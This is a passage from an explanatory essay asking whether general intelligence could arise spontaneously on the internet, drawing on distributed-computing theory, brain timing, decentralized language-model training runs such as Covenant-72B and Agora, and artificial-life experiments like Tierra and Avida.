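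In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) calls a decision a commitment if it rules out an outcome and no outcome that is still possible includes it. In an election with three voters, a machine that has seen two ballots for the same candidate can announce the winner without waiting for the third. Closing the polls while a ballot that could decide the result is on its way is a commitment, and so is choosing one of two possible leaders. Machines need locks, consensus or other coordination only to enforce commitments.

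Hellerstein and Alvaro's example of an online shopping cart shows how rarely computers may need to coordinate. Several computers can record the items a customer adds or removes and combine their lists later in any order. Only the checkout needs coordination, and even that becomes unnecessary if the customer's browser sends a list of all the changes the order should include. A mind spread over a network could similarly collect evidence and ideas without its parts agreeing, and coordinate them when it had to spend money or sign a contract. It could also leave each such decision to one machine, so that the machines would not have to agree.

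These theorems also concern programs that must never give inconsistent results. People often hold beliefs that contradict each other and are still generally intelligent. The moving agents that took majority votes in earlier simulations usually agreed correctly, though nothing guaranteed that they would. A mind that can tolerate occasional mistakes needs consensus even less often than the theorems imply.

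### Timing in brains

Each neuron in a brain fires when its own inputs push it past a threshold. The brain has no equivalent of the clock that sets the pace of signals on a processor chip. Biologists do call one small region, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's master clock, but it keeps track of the time of day and doesn't control when neurons fire.

Large groups of neurons do have rhythms, however. Theta rhythms repeat about four to eight times a second, and gamma rhythms about 30 to 80 times, sometimes more. In 2005, the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed that these rhythms control which groups communicate. A group of neurons is easier to excite at some points in its cycle, so signals that arrive then have more effect. Two groups with well-matched rhythms would therefore influence each other strongly.

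Others doubt that gamma is regular enough for this. Samuel Burns, Dajun Xing and Robert Shapley reported in 2011 that gamma activity in the visual cortex of monkeys looked more like filtered noise than the ticking of a clock. Even if Fries is right, his proposal only requires pairs of groups of neurons to match their timing for a while, not the whole brain to be synchronised.

Some brain functions do depend on precise timing. People locate sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the two ears, which is less than a millisecond. Learning can also depend on the order in which neurons fire. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found in 1998 that a synapse between cultured rat neurons grew stronger if the sending neuron fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fired shortly after. The synapse needs no shared clock for this because both signals reach the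 same spot, which in Lamport's terms makes them events at a single machine.

People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected give a rough idea of how much ability depends on keeping the two halves consistent. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested such patients by showing a picture to only one hemisphere. Patients often could not name an object shown only to the right hemisphere, but could pick it out with their left hand. Both hemispheres kept responding with different information, much as the computers in Tokyo and London might after their link breaks. The patients could still talk, reason and manage most of daily life, although some deeper connections between their hemispheres remained.

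### Synchronisation without a designer

Natural systems can also synchronise without being designed to. Cells from the suprachiasmatic nucleus keep slightly different daily rhythms when biologists separate them, but in intact tissue they synchronise one another. Some firefly species flash in unison because each insect adjusts its timing when it sees the others flash.

Synchronisation has even arisen by accident on the internet. In the early 1990s, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson investigated why some networks lost packets at regular intervals. Routers were sending updates on timers that people had assumed would stay independent. But a router that received an update while preparing its own processed both before resetting its timer, so the two routers restarted their timers at nearly the same moment. More routers joined the cluster until they all sent updates at once and overloaded the network.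 Floyd and Jacobson proposed adding randomness to the timers to prevent the routers from synchronising.

Premise 4 is therefore false about timing, since synchronisation can arise by itself, even where engineers don't want it. But routers that send messages at the same moment don't necessarily hold the same information. Keeping stored information consistent is harder, and people designed all the protocols that guarantee it on computers. Ant colonies that choose a nest by quorum usually reach agreement naturally, but not always. An intelligence that needed guaranteed agreement would have to use protocols that people had built for databases and payments.

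### How much delay costs

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes 50 milliseconds to go 10,000 km and another 50 to return. If each exchange depends on the result of the one before, two computers that far apart can complete at most ten a second. Better software or hardware at the two ends can't raise this limit. Real connections are slower, because cables don't run in straight lines and packets wait in queues.

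Signals travel far more slowly in the brain than in optical fibre, but they have less distance to cover. In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to pass from one human hemisphere to the other through a nerve fibre of average thickness. Inside a data centre, light crosses 200 metres of optical fibre in a microsecond. Switches and software add much more delay. A common rule of thumb is half a millisecond for a round trip, although specialised equipment needs only a few microseconds.

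| Connection | Round trip | Dependent exchanges per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network in a data centre | 0.5 milliseconds | 2,000 |
| Between the hemispheres of a brain | about 50 milliseconds | 20 |
| 10,000 km of fibre | 100 milliseconds | 10 |

Simon Thorpe and colleagues found in 1996 that about 150 milliseconds after a picture appears, people's brain activity differs depending on whether it shows an animal. In that time, a signal could cross between the hemispheres at most six times, or cross 10,000 km of fibre three times, so by this measure the internet is only about twice as slow as a brain.

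Most steps in a brain cover much shorter distances, so a fairer comparison counts all of them. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond and people carry out many complex mental tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, so these tasks can involve no more than about 100 steps in a row. If each of 100 steps had to cross 10,000 km, a task that takes a person half a second would take five seconds. Conversation with such a mind would be tediously slow, but it could still write a good legal brief.

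Delay therefore slows a network-wide mind but doesn't make it impossible. The slowdown depends on how much each computer can do between messages. In 50 milliseconds, a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 150 million cycles, while a neuron can fire a few times at most. A computer that waits a tenth of a second for each reply is idle 99 per cent of the time if it works for a millisecond between exchanges, but only 1 per cent of the time if it works for ten seconds. Searching a large library or testing many separate hypotheses would therefore lose almost no time. In AI training, computers normally exchange results after every small step, so delay slows it badly unless researchers change the method to synchronise less often.

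Long chains of reasoning slow down most if each step needs information from a different continent. A thousand dependent exchanges take half a second in a data centre and 100 seconds across 10,000 km. Physical tasks with deadlines can become impossible. A ball thrown at 20 metres a second travels two metres during a 100-millisecond round trip, so a robot that needs instructions from the other side of the world will often miss it. Keeping shared memory up to date for every part is also slow, because each change has to wait for distant machines. Waiting for a majority of machines instead of all of them helps, since a few slow ones then don't delay the change.

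Ringo and his colleagues suggested that the brain's two hemispheres specialise because of the delay between them. If signals take too long to cross, the brain does better to keep a rapid task on one side. Kleppmann describes a similar arrangement in databases that keep strict order within each data centre and let updates travel between centres later. An intelligence on the internet would be under the same pressure to do its fast thinking in one place, and the faster it needed to think, the less of the internet it could use.

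## What AI models trained over the internet show

Several AI models were trained over the internet on computers that joined and left partway through. These training runs test premises 2 and 3 directly, because what each model had learned had to survive changes in the computers and network links it ran on.

### Why ordinary training needs constant exchange

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a formula that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In each step of gradient training, a computer runs the model on a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors. Large models need many thousands of these steps.

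Training on a single chip would take far too long, so developers use thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their results before changing any parameters, which keeps the copies identical. If the model is too large for one chip's memory, developers also split the model across chips, which then have to pass intermediate results to one another within each step.

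Either way, no step can finish until every chip has done its part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Developers save the model often so that when a machine breaks, they can replace it with a spare and restart from the last saved copy. If machines left every few minutes, as they may when volunteers own them, the training would restart so often that it would hardly advance.

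Internet connections are also slow compared with the links in a data centre, which carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second. Suppose a model has 72 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, or 144 gigabytes in total. Sending them all once over a connection of 500 megabits a second takes about 38 minutes. In a run of 186,000 steps with one transfer per step, the transfers alone would take more than 13 years. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut each transfer to about 23 seconds, which is still too long if the chips have to wait for it after every step.

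### Fewer and smaller messages

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a model of this size over ordinary internet connections by sending smaller messages less often.

1. Every contributor started with the same model and trained it for 30 steps on its own share of the text, without communicating.
2. It compared the new parameters with the old ones to find the total change.
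3. It compressed this change and uploaded it.
4. A validator, which is a program that scores the uploads, chose which ones to use.
5. All the contributors downloaded the chosen changes, averaged them and applied the average, so they had identical models again.

The whole run took about 186,000 steps but only about 6,200 exchanges.

A contributor compressed the change by dividing it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeping only the 64 largest in each block. Each number kept took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore needed 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction.

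Discarding more than 98 per cent of the numbers would do a lot of damage if it always left out the same parameters. Each contributor therefore stored whatever it had not sent and added 95 per cent of it to the next round's change. Suppose a parameter should change by 1 unit in every round, but only changes of more than 3 units are large enough to send. The accumulated change is 1 after the first round, then 1.95, 2.85 and 3.71, so the contributor sends it in the fourth round.

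Training in this way works less well than ordinary training because the copies diverge between exchanges, and performance falls further as the number of copies grows. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, going from one copy to eight reduces performance as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating this pattern suggests that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to perform equally well.

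Since anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards, some contributors might have sent useless changes or copied someone else's. To catch useless changes, the validator measured the model's errors on a small sample of text with and without each contributor's change. To catch copying, it compared how much the change helped on the text assigned to that contributor and on other text. A change that helped more on the other text received a negative score, because real training on the assigned text should have helped most there. The system also rescaled the changes to a typical size so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a very large one.

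### Training with strangers' computers

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its contributors were strangers to one another, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, not ordinary home computers.

At least 70 different contributors took part in the run. On average, 24.4 sent in a change each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Because of this surplus, another contributor could quickly replace one who left. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with only 10 billion parameters, needed about 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training, so its chips were training 82 per cent of the time.

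Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models of similar size trained in data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
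| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The scores are close, although LLaMA-2-70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and K2 on 1.4 trillion. The three models were also trained on different text, which affects the comparison. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU until its developers switched to a more carefully chosen mixture of text for about the last 14 billion tokens. Its lead on that test is therefore due more to their choice of data than to how they connected the computers.

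LLaMA-2 is also a low bar, since it dates from 2023. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (*ImportAI 449*), that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Covenant-72B shows that a network whose machines change can build a useful general-purpose language model, but not that it can build strong AI.

### Splitting a model among home computers

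Every contributor to Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which is far too large for a home computer's graphics card. Agora, a system that the company Pluralis Research described in July 2026, splits the model into stages so that each machine holds only one. Pluralis used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. More than half of the 330 machines that people contributed had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, which are consumer graphics cards.

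Pluralis-8B has seven stages, and several machines hold a copy of each. A program called a trainer sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, passes the output to a machine in the second, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. The trainer then goes back through the same machines in reverse order so that each can calculate how to change its own parameters. If a machine disappears, the trainer uses another one from the same stage. It also gives more work to faster machines.

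Without compression, one stage's output for 4,096 tokens of text would be 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that each stage's output can be reconstructed exactly from about a hundredth as many numbers.

The copies of a stage gradually drift apart because each learns from different text. Every 20 steps, the copies average a different twentieth of their parameters while training continues, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues found that the copies' values for a parameter spread out steadily after each averaging and came back together at the next. The copies are never all identical, but training can work despite small differences, so it doesn't need the guaranteed agreement that the consensus theorem rules out.

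Pluralis allowed about 60 contributed machines at a time, and over the run it recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A new machine first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. For the next 400 steps, the machine received the averages without adding to them. It then processed real text for 100 steps, still without its parameters counting towards the averages, before taking part fully. At about 50 seconds a step, catching up took around seven hours. If a machine failed in two out of three rounds of averaging, it shut itself down.

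Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The model's errors rose briefly, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. To test how many failures the method could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues trained a smaller model with a billion parameters and deliberately made some machines fail during averaging. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines completed each round, and sped up again once the faulty machines were gone.

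Agora processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional cluster with the same total chip capacity would. Delay seems to have been part of the reason. Contributors with the longest delays, 60 to 80 milliseconds, processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with delays below 20, whereas bandwidth above the required 200 megabits a second made no difference. However, the machines with long delays tended to have different graphics cards, so delay may not explain the whole gap.

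Pluralis also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Pluralis-8B made slightly larger errors in training than this model. Both used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression. Avraham and colleagues did not compare the two models' scores on ability tests like those used for Covenant-72B.

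A trained model can also run on scattered home computers. In BigScience's *Petals* project, each volunteer loads part of a model and joins others who have the rest. Together they can generate up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is enough for a chatbot. Generating text this way is hard to speed up over the internet because each token has to pass through every part of the model before the next one can start.

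### How far this kind of training can grow

Training over the internet began on a small scale. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run that volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days. A standard eight-chip machine would have taken more than three months.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The most advanced models used about 1,000 times more computation, but that amount was growing only about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

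Epoch AI thought bandwidth would probably not prevent this. Developers had not yet combined all the known ways of reducing communication, and splitting a model into stages, called pipelining, becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers gives each stage about four times as much calculation to do but only twice as much data to send, so its chips spend less of their time waiting. However, many of the methods were untested together or at a large scale. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey from October 2026, reports that most systems still deal with only one concern, such as pipelining.

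Epoch AI expected computing power to be the harder problem. Even the largest data centres had less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so in principle there was plenty elsewhere, but someone would have to persuade its owners to contribute it. Epoch AI used two earlier networks as guides.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would be enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, which pays its members, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI chips and buildings could have trained a frontier model in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet might grow by another 30 to 3,000 times but was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

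More recent figures suggest that the gap is not closing. Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate of training computation for any model is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A common rule of thumb for training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this rule, Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra, and Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10²², about 30,000 times fewer.

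Epoch AI's estimates for earlier training runs over the internet went up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the record had grown 20-fold a year, it would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, so if Covenant-72B is still the largest, growth has been much slower. Meanwhile, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

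This gap matters less for premises 2 and 3 than for companies, because it is mainly about who owns the chips, and neither premise concerns ownership.

### A fixed organisation on changing machines

These models needed a "fixed architecture" in only one of the three senses, a fixed organisation. Machines came and went, and the links between them changed. In Agora, even two consecutive pieces of text could pass through different machines. But the number of layers, the formula that used the parameters and the rules for averaging stayed the same. The parameters changed as the model learned, but by a rule that all the machines shared.

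What the model had learned was stored as data, so it could outlast any particular machine. A graphics card that joined Agora in June could load what the model had learned on other cards in May. This is a large advantage over a brain, which cannot copy the strengths of its synapses into new neurons.

The evidence from Agora is weakened by the stable core of 44 machines that Pluralis ran, with 8 in the first stage, 16 in the last and 4 in each of the five middle stages. The first and last stages were closed to contributors and provided about 30 per cent of the computing capacity. Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging, because if a machine left while averaging its share of the parameters, every copy would miss that update.

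The fixed core made training more reliable and efficient, and may have helped the model survive, but its machines were as replaceable as the others. In a test before the run, Pluralis researchers shut down four of their own machines in one stage in the middle of averaging. That round was incomplete, but the following ones were normal.

Both systems also relied on central services. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their changes through one company's cloud storage, and the validator selected which contributors' changes to use. In Agora, a program called the Authorizer admitted machines and assigned them to stages. It rejected any machine with a download speed below 200 megabits per second or a delay above 80 milliseconds, so the model did not depend on the slowest or most distant parts of the internet.

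These models are stronger evidence against premise 2 than the Hopfield network was, because they learned language and a wide range of facts instead of a single picture. Premise 3 is true of the internet's hardware, but software running on a selected part of the internet can have a stable architecture of its own.

### What the developers supplied

None of these models emerged spontaneously. Pluralis and Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, set out to build them. They chose the model design, the training text, the objective of predicting the next token, and the protocol that let the machines work together. Some contributors may only have wanted the rewards, but the developers wanted the whole system to produce a capable language model.

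The developers also made adjustments during the training. When Covenant-72B had fewer contributors than expected, its developers lengthened the schedule that controlled how much the parameters changed at each step. Later, when progress began to stall, they reduced the size of each round's update. They chose better text for the final part of the run, and afterwards they trained a chat version without the network of contributors. Pluralis had to keep giving its trainers new text as they ran out, and it adjusted the number of machines in its own stages to prevent delays.

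Engineers also designed the fault tolerance. In Agora, they had each new machine wait 400 steps before contributing to the averages, because the system took that long to average every parameter once. These runs therefore provide no example of spontaneous fault tolerance. Both teams published their methods, so others can reuse the protocols, but a program that used them to train a model would still need an objective and data.

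These models also depended on the internet only during training. Covenant-72B is a file of about 145 gigabytes that can run on a single machine with several large chips, and it keeps its abilities if that machine is disconnected from the internet. The network that trained it did not become intelligent as a whole, except in the limited sense that all its members held copies of an increasingly capable model.

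The developers' most important contribution was the objective, because it solved the credit assignment problem. Using it, every machine could calculate which changes to its parameters would improve the predictions, and the validator could test whether a stranger's changes had helped. Without a developer, capable software could appear on the internet only if something else favoured better programs over worse ones, such as competition for memory and processor time.

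## Whether intelligent software could evolve on a network

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without anyone designing it. If it did the same with software, the result would be spontaneous in the strongest sense possible on the internet, because nobody would have designed the intelligent programs or any of their parts, even though people designed the computers they ran on.

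### What selection needs

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: things must copy themselves, the copies must vary, and some variants must reproduce more than others. Evolving an intelligence would also take a long time.

Computers on the internet constantly copy software, usually on instructions from a person or another program. A few programs, such as computer viruses, copy themselves.

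Variation is much rarer because engineers work hard to prevent it. Checksums and other forms of fault tolerance, which premise 4 treats as necessary for an intelligence, remove most of the copying errors that evolution would need. Lenski and colleagues point out that computer viruses mutate and evolve only if someone intervenes.

Programs differ in how well they survive, because people keep and share software they find useful and delete the rest. But new versions mostly come from programmers who change the code on purpose, so this process is closer to design than to natural selection.

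Time may be less of a problem. If a line of animals had one generation a year for 600 million years, a program that reproduced once a second would go through as many generations in 19 years. But some abilities take longer than a second to become useful. A program can benefit from planning a week ahead only if it runs for a week.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying could begin without a designer. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Their programming language had ten instructions for moving two pointers, changing a byte, copying a byte from one pointer to the other and repeating a loop. Most of the 256 possible byte values did nothing.

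In each round, the computer joined the programs into random pairs, ran each pair as a single program of 128 bytes, and split it in two again. A program could overwrite both itself and its partner, so any code that happened to copy itself onto its partner would spread. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Few of these programs could have been present at the start, because they took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. Random mutations were not necessary, since self-copying programs also took over in about half of the runs without them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs kept modifying themselves and one another.

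Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) corrected this explanation in *BFF*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original. They built a detector that can recognise a copier before it spreads. On average, the soup produced its first copier after about 5 million programs. Completely random strings needed 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions needed only 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, though a copier cannot spread without it.

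How easily copiers appear also depends on the programming language. One version of Forth allows a copier only one byte long, and in almost all runs copiers took over within 1,000 rounds. In a version of SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write had 25 bytes. It spread when they planted it in the soup, but no copier arose on its own in billions of executions. If only one string of 25 bytes worked, the chance of hitting it at random would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other strings probably work too, but the odds still fall steeply as the required length grows.

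Self-copying programs also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. This makes the result more relevant to actual computers, but the researchers ran the code in a permissive simulation. If a program tried to use a memory address that didn't exist, the simulation substituted one that did. Programs could also overwrite their neighbours, whereas a modern operating system normally stops a program that tries to write outside its own memory.

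### Tierra and its networked version

The biologist Thomas Ray had earlier started with a self-copying program he wrote himself, rather than waiting for one to arise. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes his simulated computer, Tierra, which had room for about 60,000 instructions. The ancestor program had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit, and when the memory was 80 per cent full it began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made errors. The programs had no goal, but they competed for memory and processor time.

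Parasites soon evolved. The ancestor used short patterns of 0s and 1s to mark its parts, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring with no copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, one another's code, so the offspring used a neighbour's routine to copy themselves.

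Ray had not planned these parasites or what followed. Some programs became immune to them, and new parasites got around the immunity. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, which ended up copying their exploiters instead of themselves. After the parasites died out, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups, followed by 27-instruction cheats that took advantage of the groups.

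But Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra inevitably entered "permanent evolutionary stasis". He had explained one of the main obstacles in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995). A program of 20 to 60 bytes could outcompete a more complex one because it took less time to copy itself.

Ray hoped that evolution on a network would favor complex programs. He proposed running Tierra on thousands of computers whose owners would donate spare processor time. The time available on each machine would vary as its owner worked and slept, so a program might get more of it by checking conditions on other machines and moving. Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet every day to stay on the night side. He wanted to set off a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals more than 500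 million years ago.

Under the plan, computer owners could shut Tierra down whenever they liked, which the *Network Tierra FAQ* calls a "local catastrophe" for the programs on that machine. A line of programs with copies elsewhere would survive, as a species can survive a forest fire. Evolution therefore doesn't need fixed machines or wiring, so the instability in premise 3 would not by itself prevent it.

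The networked ancestor ran ten processes in parallel, which Ray compared to the cells of an animal. Two copied the program, and eight collected data about other machines to help choose where its offspring should go. Selection usually eliminated an early, faulty version of the sensing code within a day but preserved a working version. Ray and Hart (1999) reported in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* that the programs evolved various ways to find processor time on the network.

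The project's measure of success was an increase in the number of cell types, and accounts of the outcome conflict. Ray reported that the sensing cells had divided into two types with different tasks, raising the total from two to three. *WebAL Comes of Age* (Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, 2016), a review of artificial life on the web, says that after five years the project had failed to achieve an increase. Ray said that significant differences between cells were hard to distinguish from trivial ones. Even if he was right about the new type, one additional cell type is far from a Cambrian explosion.

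### Rewards for intermediate steps

Lenski and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to study how selection produces a complex ability. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could only copy itself. Programs got extra processor time for performing any of nine logical functions on 32-bit strings. The reward ranged from doubling a program's speed for the simplest function to multiplying it by 32 for the most complex, EQU, which marks every position where two strings match.

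The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tested more variants, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. EQU requires many instructions that work together, and without the smaller rewards, selection did not preserve the simpler functions that could have supplied them. No particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU.

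Progress was not always steady. In one population, the last mutation before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability.

Avida's programs could copy themselves from the start. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started from random code. They divided 524,288 Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being paired with another from 30 per cent to as much as 100 per cent, but the program still had to copy itself.

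Copying and calculation evolved together. The first copiers to spread filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of polynomials solved fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which freed space for calculation. Populations that faced a single hard polynomial in isolation failed even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. They succeeded when programs occasionally met others from groups with easier problems, because a solution to one problem could become the starting point for another.

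In both experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and checked the answers. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed all scoring and let simulated organisms survive as long as they stayed within limits on energy and other resources. Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs, but the complexity of the organisms' behaviour levelled off in all seven. The system still depended on two regulating mechanisms that Sharma had designed, one of which reintroduced old types when novelty ran low. Without either of them, more than 90 per cent of runs failed.

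A later version showed more growth. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, gave the organisms neural networks that could expand, protected new types from early competition, and let the environments evolve too. Over 5,000 generations, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 and the organisms' behaviour became more varied. But the detailed tests came from a single run, so it is too early to say whether such growth would continue.

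Small steps towards general intelligence do not help programs survive or multiply on the internet. General intelligence might still evolve if competing programs created harder and harder problems for one another. Ray gave the example of tropical forests on white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species live in a very simple physical environment because most of them have adapted to other living things. Tierra's parasites show that programs can create such problems for one another, but in Tierra the process stalled.

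The programs evolved so far have also been tiny. Ray wrote that no evolving program in the experiments he knew of had contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. The programs in Cicala's experiment had 256 bits each. Covenant-72B, the language model trained over the internet, has more than a trillion bits of parameters.

### Why ordinary software rarely evolves

Most random changes to ordinary software break it. Ray called conventional machine code "brittle" because almost no possible sequence of instructions is a working program. For example, if a program jumps to address 1,000 and a mutation inserts one instruction before that address, the code the program needs moves to 1,001 and the jump goes to the wrong place.

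Ray designed Tierra's language to avoid this. A jump contains a short pattern instead of an address, and the computer searches nearby memory for the matching pattern, so the jump still works if the code has moved. The language also has only 32 instructions. Many real processors use 32-bit instructions, which allow about four billion possibilities, so a mutation has far more ways to go wrong.

The Z80 experiments show that programs are not always brittle, at least when they are only 16 or 32 bytes long. Changes also need not be random. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes new programs to defeat earlier ones in Core War, a game where programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Over many rounds, the programs converged towards a single general-purpose style of play. A language model can propose sensible changes, which avoids much of the brittleness.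 But this kind of evolution on the internet would depend on a capable model that a laboratory had already trained.

Operators are another obstacle. Ray expected that even volunteers would switch Tierra off within days, weeks or months if they got nothing out of it. Security staff try to remove unauthorised self-copying programs much sooner. The threat of removal mainly favours programs that use few resources and attract little attention, neither of which requires general intelligence. A long contest with defenders might reward greater ability, as contests between species sometimes do, but defenders can change their methods on purpose without waiting for a useful mutation, as the programs would have to.

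Researchers also run the software best suited to evolution in environments built for it, isolated from the rest of the internet. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who warned in the early 1990s that artificial life might escape into computer networks. Ray's programs could run only on Tierra's simulated computer, and were just data to a real one.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

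In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that nobody could create the conditions for an AI to evolve spontaneously. They are answering an argument they attribute to David Chalmers.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

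Landgrebe and Smith accept the first step but reject the second, because they think it treats evolution and human activity as equivalent. Human intelligence came from an immense series of mostly chance events, driven by every organism's urge to survive and reproduce. They say that nobody knows how to engineer this drive or imitate evolutionary pressure, except in very artificial conditions such as those in a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than intelligent life, so anyone who could emulate evolution could build an intelligence directly.

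The experiments with random code cast doubt on the claim about the drive. A program that copies itself spreads whether or not it has an urge to do so, and in the *Computational Life* experiments nobody engineered the copying. Researchers have also created evolutionary pressure many times. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Avida is just another Petri dish. Nothing resembling human intelligence has evolved in such a system so far, but that isn't enough to establish their claim that it can't.

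The claim that reproducing evolution would be harder than building a mind seems to come from confusing the history of life with the process behind it. Reproducing every event that led to humans would indeed be harder, but copying, mutation and competition can be programmed in a few pages of code, and they can produce results that the programmer doesn't understand.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right that people cannot create the conditions for evolution, those conditions might still arise on the internet by accident, as they did on Earth without anyone creating them. The argument they attribute to Chalmers doesn't show that this would happen, since it concerns what people can produce.

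Landgrebe and Smith claim more broadly that people cannot engineer machine intelligence at all, even at the level of an insect. They base this claim on a distinction between systems that mathematics can model well, such as planetary orbits, and complex systems, such as animals, the weather and conversations. They argue that complex systems keep developing new kinds of behaviour, so no record of such a system's past is representative of its future, and a model trained on recorded conversations must soon fail in a way that no person would. They concluded that machines could not learn to hold real conversations and that trained models would always be limited to narrow tasks.

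Language models are strong evidence against this. They hold long conversations on subjects that nobody chose in advance, and the same model can translate, write programs and explain a legal document. They still occasionally make mistakes that a person would not, but Landgrebe and Smith predicted much worse. Their other main example was a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco traffic, where Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in the car since 2023. Its cars can get advice from remote staff, but they do most of the driving themselves.

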